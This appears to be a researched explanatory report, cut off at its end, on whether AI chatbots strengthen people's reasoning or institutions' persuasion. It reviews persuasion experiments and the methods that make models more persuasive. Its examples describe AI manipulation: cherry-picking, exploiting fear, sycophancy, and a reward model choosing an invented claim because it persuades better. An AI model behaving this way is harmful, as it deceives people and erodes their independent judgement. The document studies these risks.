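# Will AI mainly help people reason or mainly help institutions persuade them?

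## What would it mean for AI to help people reason, or to help institutions persuade them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text how to produce fluent replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

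People ask AI systems about medicines, car repairs and politics. The same technology can also argue for a position that somebody else has chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots changed people's stated views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Influence over public belief could shift towards ordinary people who use AI to think things through, towards institutions, or towards whoever shapes what the systems say. Institutions here means organised bodies with the resources to influence the public, such as governments, parties, companies and lobbies.

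### Three channels

AI can influence a person's beliefs by targeting them with persuasion, acting as their personal assistant, or selecting the information they see. These channels differ in who decides the purpose of the exchange.

In targeted persuasion, an institution sends the message. A political campaign might have a model send voters unsolicited texts and answer their replies. The campaign is then the deployer, the organisation that instructs a model for its own purpose, and it chooses the goal. Campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way conversations. Models follow instructions to persuade in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue either for or against conspiracy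 theories about which their 3,996 American participants were unsure, and average belief moved in the instructed direction. The provider, the company that builds a model and sets its default behaviour, can still prevent such uses. In those experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

An assistant is a general-purpose AI system that a person consults on their own initiative. The user chooses the goal and the subject, can ask for the other side, and can end the conversation. But the provider determines much of how the assistant answers, partly through post-training, the further training that shapes how an already built model behaves. Post-training affects which claims the assistant treats as settled and when it declines to take a side. A government with leverage over the provider could also influence these choices.

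Curation means selecting and ranking the information a person sees, as search answers, summaries and feeds do. The provider chooses the goal, which might be accuracy, relevance or the time people spend on the site. A reader may have typed the query, but sees only what the system selects. This selection can change the reader's beliefs without anyone making an argument. In the US, 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

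Real products mix the three. Matthews's *Pro-social media* describes how users of the social network X ask the chatbot Grok to settle points of fact in public arguments. Grok is an assistant to the person who asks, but its answer is also content that the platform shows to the thousands who scroll past the thread.

### Persuasion, manipulation and independent judgement

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them, whether the means are fair or not. This follows a Google DeepMind paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word only for offering reasons that people can inspect and reject.

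On their definitions, an AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Manipulation need not involve a lie, since playing on someone's fear can influence them without creating a false belief.

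Independent judgement means forming a belief by weighing reasons one can inspect and could reject. It does not require working alone. McKenna points out in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that people have much of their knowledge only because they depend on others for it. A patient who takes a doctor's advice after asking the reasons for it and hearing the alternatives has exercised independent judgement.

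An invented case shows how little the facts alone settle. A town is to vote on charging drivers who enter its centre. A trial in a similar town produced four findings:

- traffic fell by 12%;
- bus journeys became four minutes faster;
- shop takings dropped by 5% in the first six months;
- takings were back at their old level after eighteen months.

Suppose a campaign against the charge uses a chatbot to text a café owner. The chatbot might give all four findings, link to the trial report, and argue that six lean months are too many for a business on thin margins. This is one-sided advocacy, but it is also rational persuasion, because the owner can open the report and reply that takings recovered. Alternatively, the chatbot might infer from her messages that she is anxious about her rent, mention only the 5% drop, ask how long she could keep paying her staff, and press her to pledge her vote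 tonight. Every statement would be true, but the chatbot would be hiding the finding most relevant to her worry and using that worry to rush her so that she doesn't look for it. El-Sayed and colleagues list both cherry-picking and stirring up negative emotions among the features that let a model manipulate people.

The second version is unfair, but not because it adapts the argument to a café owner. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation (adapting a message to what is known about the recipient), and suggest that giving good reasons can include fitting them to the listener. A fair campaigner would tell the café owner how cafés did in the trial. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the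 client's body in the same session.

Suppose the owner then asks her own assistant. It might set out all four findings and ask how many months of lower takings she could absorb. Or it might respond to her hostility to the charge by agreeing with her, which is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. If she only runs a search, the summary at the top might report the early drop in takings but leave out the recovery. She could reason flawlessly from that summary and still end up with a false picture. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams, a philosopher, says that perfectly rational people can hold inaccurate beliefs because they saw selective evidence or trusted the wrong sources.

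So influence can be fair or unfair whether it comes through an institution or an assistant, since either can help someone reason or manipulate them. An answer about who gains from AI therefore has to consider separately who chose the goal and how the influence works. McKenna adapts a definition on which rational persuasion requires someone who intends to change a mind by giving reasons alone. McKenna doubts that AI systems have intentions and so assigns the intention to the people who deploy them, which makes the campaign the persuader in the café owner's case.

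### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on targeted persuasion comes from one kind of experiment. Participants read a statement about policy and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with a persuader or to have a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards, participants rate the statement again. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the rating was the average of three such questions, the statements covered ten British policy issues, and the typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges over 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

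Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss road charges with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't. Randomly assigning people makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a difference afterwards suggests that the conversation caused it. People's answers also drift when they are asked the same question twice, and fifteen minutes of pleasant typing may itself affect the second answer. The control group therefore chats and answers twice too, but without hearing the argument.

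Suppose two hundred people rate the statement "The town should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half then talk with an AI that argues for the charge, and the other half talk with an AI about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the charge | 45 | 54 | +9 |
| AI chats about gardening | 45 | 47 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is 54 − 47 = 7 percentage points. The raw change of 9 would overstate it, because 2 of those points appeared without any persuasion. Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating, so researchers also adjust statistically for each person's first rating.

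The 7 is a difference in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The average could have risen by 7 points because all hundred people in the persuasion group moved up by 7, or because ten moved from 15 to 85 and the other ninety didn't move. These two cases could lead to different results in a referendum.

The number also doesn't distinguish fair influence from unfair. An honest argument and a set of made-up claims would score the same if each moved people by 7 points, so researchers need further measurements to tell them apart. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Researchers can also test whether a change lasts, by asking people again months later, or whether it affects behaviour. In one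 of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so a one-point effect meant one extra penny per person.

The method fits targeted persuasion best, because the deployer has picked a side and the scale can record movement towards it. Someone who consults an assistant may have no side in mind, so a study of that use has to measure something else, such as whether people get better at telling true political statements from false ones. All these experiments are also artificial in that the researchers pay people to take part.

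### Four expectations

Informed observers disagree about where this leads. McKenna expects the danger to come from institutions. Well-resourced actors could use AI on a huge scale to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society uses to discuss its affairs, even if AI is no more persuasive than a human.

The economist Lionel Page sees a way for citizens to be the main beneficiaries of AI. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines voters using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects easy checking to weaken experts who rely on claims the public cannot assess. The hopeful political scenario would require agents that serve each individual's interests and AI companies that have limited central influence over what the agents say.

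Others expect little to change. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them, because most people will keep consuming little political news. Simon agrees that persuading someone in a conversation is the easy part, and thinks getting their attention is harder.

A fourth group expects the public to become better informed while influence shifts to experts and AI providers. Dan Williams, quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calls language models "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion. Matthews expects them to bring people's views of reality closer together. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that providers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides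 had equal access.

### Why "mainly" needs a baseline

All of these expectations concern how AI will change the mix of advertising, news coverage, social media and talk with friends that already shapes people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the benefits of AI persuasion depend "on the counterfactual", meaning what people would otherwise have encountered. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so even a flawed AI campaigner might be better than the leaflet it replaces, but it might make things worse if it replaces a careful local volunteer.

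In the road-charge example, the campaign's gain depends on what would have happened without the AI conversation. If the conversation replaces a text exchange with a volunteer who would have moved the same voter by 5 points, the campaign gains 2 points, not 7. If it reaches a voter whom nobody would have contacted, the campaign gains the full 7.

The baseline for assistants and curation is where people get information now. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey of 48 markets in which 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, 52% use television and 51% use news organisations' own sites and apps. AI chatbots are used by 10%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that this is up from 7% a year earlier, though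 only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. In a Pew poll that Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes, 36% of American adults turn first to a preferred news organisation for breaking news, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. Chatbots probably compete more directly with search than with the evening news. Kotran cites a Pew finding that 42% of American adults use them to look for information, more than for any other purpose.

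Whether chatbots seem good for public reasoning can depend on what they are compared with. Matthews expects them to give most people broadly similar accounts of the world. That looks like an improvement over social media feeds that show each user a different reality. The comparison with American network television is less flattering, because the shared picture it gave viewers was narrow. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to three newscasts. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the civil rights activists challenging segregation on buses in the South.

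Researchers do not yet have good figures on how often, and for whom, AI persuasion replaces other persuasion rather than reaching people who would otherwise have encountered none. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the open problems.

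## How persuasive is AI compared with people?

In live text conversation, leading AI models now change strangers' stated views more than skilled and well-paid human persuaders do. The strongest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion across 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting any data, which made it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

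### Amateurs, debaters and canvassers

Three of the experiments measured political attitudes and the fourth measured donations. The experiments used six AI models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the attitude experiments the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

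They also tried to give the humans a fair chance. The table shows who the human persuaders were, how far they moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Background | Pay | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers, representative of the UK | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
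| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
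| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also voted on which policy positions all the groups would argue, picking those they expected to argue best. The AI still moved people by about 13 points on average. The canvassers earned the most per hour and had by far the most experience, yet they did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because they normally work face to face and here they had to type.

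Group averages could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate score for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best score was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Individual scores are rough because a typical persuader had only ten or twenty conversations, but the researchers found no more apparent exceptions than chance would produce. The AI also led on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

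Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed).

The humans' choice of approach doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

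A better objection is that the chat format favored the AI. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and humans couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. The AI's lead over the best debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length. So the experiments don't show that AI makes a better case in the same number of words, though no campaign that uses AI has a reason to slow it down.

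### Can people learn to catch up?

People have become better at board games by playing against superior machines. To test whether AI could also make people more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

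The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.5 to 2.5. The coaching may have achieved nothing. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table is lower than 6.0 because it compares them with the AI's average across three experiments.)

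The researchers conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap with AI. That seems right for eight hours of training, but years of practice alongside AI could have a different effect. The more realistic comparison may be with a canvasser who uses AI to draft replies, which the ban on pasting ruled out.

### Does the lead extend to money?

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.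 Participants then chose how much of their £1 bonus to donate.

People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

The experiment shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers, but giving away a small study bonus is weak evidence about larger decisions. The participants had only just received the £1, and they could donate it without getting out a bank card. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36.50 each on average, out of their own money. A professional fundraiser's skill may lie largely in overcoming a reluctance that people hardly feel about a £1 windfall. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the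 stakes were low, and they list votes and large or recurring donations among the things still to test. The result doesn't justify expecting the AI to raise three times as much as canvassers on the street.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions on a policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested candidate preferences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025) by randomly assigning voters to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. They told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversations had only three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

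The American experiment took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election and involved 2,306 people. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump had a modest effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron reports a shift of 1.51 points, while Czarnek reports 2.3 in Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025).

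Chatbots shifted voters much more in other contests than in the US presidential race between Trump and Harris. The researchers tested 1,530 Canadians in the week before the federal election of April 2025, and 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the presidential vote that May. In both countries, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report that an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit effect. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, and so had firmer opinions of them.

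Warmer feelings towards a candidate don't always become votes. After talking to the chatbots, about 10% of the Canadian and Polish participants said they now intended to vote differently, compared with 4% of the Americans, David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own.

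Lin and colleagues did not include human persuaders. They compared their American result with earlier experiments on video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, and found the chatbot's effect roughly four times as large. But those experiments had different participants and settings. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to such comparisons and include an advertisement in their own experiment.

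Their benchmark covers seven models and 19,145 participants in two experiments. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that US state colleges charge residents. Others chatted with one of four models that argued for the same policy. The advertisement raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3. The least persuasive model, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

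The direct evidence comparing AI with advertising is narrower than the headline numbers suggest, because it covers only four models and one video. The first experiment was also meant to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced it with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from their earlier research, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. That gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the models. Their second experiment, in November 2025, added Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 but had no advertisement.

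The chatbots also had more time with each person. A typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the model, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. The comparison is fair for a campaign that wants to know what a single contact achieves, but it isn't a fair test of whether chatbots or people argue better.

### Why earlier studies found a tie

Only a year earlier, the evidence pointed to a draw. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that had directly compared AI with humans. Together these had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate comparisons. Since the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

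g = (AI's average result − humans' average result) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Here g is AI's lead over people divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results are spread, with a small correction for sample size. If people's ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would be a lead of half a point for AI, and a five-point lead like the one over elite debaters would be a g of 0.2.

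The results behind this average varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used the older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message, so the AI could not answer their doubts.

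In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes the later lead to newer models and live conversation. The meta-analysis is consistent with that explanation but can't establish it. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, single messages did much worse than conversations. But that analysis used only 12 comparisons, which is very few for the method, and it also made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn against relying on it. None of the three factors made a statistically significant difference when considered separately.

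*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) supplied nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis. The team first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, and each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI. The team then repeated the experiment, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the AI was no more persuasive.

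By August 2025 the immigration advertisement was still raising support by 13.5 points, but the chatbots had reached 20.3. The models were newer, and they also wrote more than twice as much, 614 words in a typical conversation compared with 258 in the first 2025 experiment. Their instructions had changed too. The earlier ones drew on the training of door-to-door canvassers and were to listen, build rapport and use simple language. The later ones were just to persuade, or to persuade with information. Since all of this changed together, nobody can say how much of the gain came from better models.

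The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only tied with the teacher's video. This time it competed against members of the public, who earned money if they could use a live chat to talk quiz-takers into a particular answer. Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, and the answer the humans were pushing 59.9% of the time. Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the humans' did not. Quiz-takers seem to have noticed that Claude was pushing wrong answers about half the time.

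Newer models probably explain part of the change since 2025. But the results from slowing the AI down suggest that much of its current lead comes from being able to write long replies in a live exchange, while people have to type theirs. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, six AI replies of average length would total nearly 1,800 words.

An updated meta-analysis leans the same way, though weakly. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that carries out meta-analyses and gave it much the same question. The team included two of the three researchers behind the original meta-analysis. Across eight studies, the system found that AI was slightly more persuasive than people (g = 0.143). But one of those studies measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them, and the team accepts that the system should have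 excluded it.

### Paid volunteers, strangers and text

In all of these experiments, nobody argues against the persuader, but in an election somebody usually does. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports formal debates between a language model and human experts, with independent raters picking the winners. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because judging who won a debate is a different task from changing one's own mind.

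The people being persuaded were also paid volunteers. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues earned about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. The AI's lead held up in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers checked. But none of those subgroups includes people who would never sign up for such a conversation. The paid participants also typically gave 14 minutes of attention, which few people would give to an unsolicited text. The samples cover little of the world, too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier research for concentrating on public policy and on participants in the US and UK. Lin and colleagues' work in Canada and Poland is an exception.

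The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion happens between friends, or between a doctor and a patient, and Hackenburg and colleagues say AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The café owner deciding about a road charge might give more weight to two sentences from the shopkeeper next door than to 1,800 words from a campaign's chatbot. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the debaters and canvassers did. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. By that definition, AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

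Finally, the contests took place in writing, so the human persuaders couldn't use their voices or faces. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two findings that give reason to doubt that people would win in person. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and adding skilled listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither finding comes from a spoken contest between humans and AI. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of AI persuasion in speech, 616 people talked with GPT-4o about a contested political topic. But the experiment compared different instructions to the same model, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

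## What makes AI persuasive, and does it work better for true claims?

A campaign that wants a more persuasive chatbot could choose a larger model, train the model to persuade, rewrite its instructions, or give it information about each voter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) compared these four options in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. The most advanced of the 19 models tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now several generations old, so the comparison between methods probably matters more today than any one model's score.

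### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The table shows how persuasive the models were before each change and how much the change added, both in percentage points. An open model is one that anyone can download and modify.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions ask for facts and evidence, not just for persuasion | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Open models: extra post-training for persuasion | 7.3 | 2.3 |
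| Commercial models: extra post-training for persuasion | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computation in the model's original training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Model receives personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. On average, though, the extra post-training made open models just under a third more persuasive and commercial ones about 6% more persuasive.

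Developers' ordinary post-training can matter more than either. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. So a provider might make a widely used model much more persuasive through a routine update, intentionally or not.

Model size has mattered a good deal in the past. The computation used to train the models varied more than ten-thousandfold, which corresponds to more than 6 points of persuasion at 1.6 points per tenfold increase. But the next tenfold increase would be enormously expensive, while rewriting the instructions costs almost nothing and increases persuasion more. Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

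Researchers tested eight sets of instructions for making a model persuasive. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out the person's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing). Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Human canvassers have changed minds with deep canvassing, so the technique may be less effective when an AI does the listening.

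Personalisation had the smallest effect, despite years of worry about campaigns that "microtarget" voters. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender, education, party and political knowledge, and used those details to help choose each reply. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

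Adapting to the listener may still make AI more persuasive. Even without personal information, the models could read what people wrote and answer their objections, so the experiments measured only the added effect of personal data. They also didn't include richer data, such as months of someone's private chats.

### How a reward model chooses replies

The extra post-training that worked best did not change the persuading model at all. It added a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used it as follows:

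1. They gathered 56,283 persuasive conversations, with participants' ratings of the issue before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's view would move.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts 12 or 20 possible replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model scores every draft, and the system sends the one with the highest score.
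5. The person answers, and the system repeats steps 3 and 4.

Suppose a campaign in favour of the road charge is texting the café owner, and she writes that the charge would kill her trade. One draft reply is that takings in the trial town recovered after eighteen months. Another cites an invented survey of shopkeepers who are happy with the charge. The reward model scores each draft by how far it predicts the draft would move her, regardless of whether it is true. If it predicts 4 points for the first and 5 for the second, she receives the invented survey.

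The method suits small models because they only have to produce varied drafts, and the reward model chooses among them. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were less varied. Training open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

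This matters for who can use persuasive AI, because a provider can make its own model refuse to write propaganda but can't control an open model on somebody else's computer. Still, the experiment doesn't show that a small group could do all of the training on a laptop. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with measured persuasive effects. Open models have improved so much since then that one could probably replace GPT-4o as the reward model, but the conversations are harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that this is partly because transcripts marked with persuasion results could be used to train persuasive models.

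### Do more claims persuade more?

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more fact-checkable claims. When instructed to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the instructions they compared, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions they tested, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

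In a more direct test, part of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. People exchanged as many messages with the slowed AI as with the normal one, so the loss of its lead can't be explained by people losing patience and leaving. Their ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

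The researchers randomly assigned people to the slowed AI, so the limits must have caused the drop. But the smaller number of claims may not be the reason, because the limits also cut explanations and examples and gave people more time to think of objections.

The evidence that claims in particular make AI persuasive is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density predicted 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. This is a very close fit, but only for group averages, so it doesn't mean claims explain 89% of why any individual changed their mind. Groups that made more claims could also have differed in other ways.

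One result fits poorly with the idea that AI is persuasive because it makes more claims. The figures for the debaters imply that they made only about 4.6 claims per conversation after coaching, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones.

Confident wording is another possible explanation. In their quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of certainty, such as "completely", than the human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with greater influence. Once they accounted for this wording, the number of words had no clear effect. But confident wording can't explain AI's lead in general, because the AI in the 2026 debater experiments used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

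Even if claims do persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these apart, but the difference matters for independent judgement. A café owner has weighed a reason if she changes her mind because one of 37 claims answers her worry about rent, but not if she is merely impressed by the number of claims.

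The durability of the effects is weak evidence that people were not just momentarily impressed, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it had kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect had.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford takes the findings as good news about human reason. Stafford argues that AI persuades as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that the tricks psychologists have studied add little. Even committed voters adjusted their views when a chatbot gave them reasons. AI can now hold such conversations on a huge scale, whereas each one used to require a person.

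*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) also suggests that AI persuades people mainly through the content of its messages. In the experiment, participants with false or unsupported political beliefs talked with ChatGPT, though some thought they were talking with a human expert or an ordinary person. Overall, 29% switched to a more accurate belief. Those who knew they were talking with ChatGPT were not especially easy to persuade, so its success didn't depend on special trust in AI. But Goel points out that if the messages themselves persuade people, anybody can use the same method to spread falsehoods.

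### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Stafford's argument is strongest if the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, meaning it scored them above 50 out of 100. (Its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.) But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

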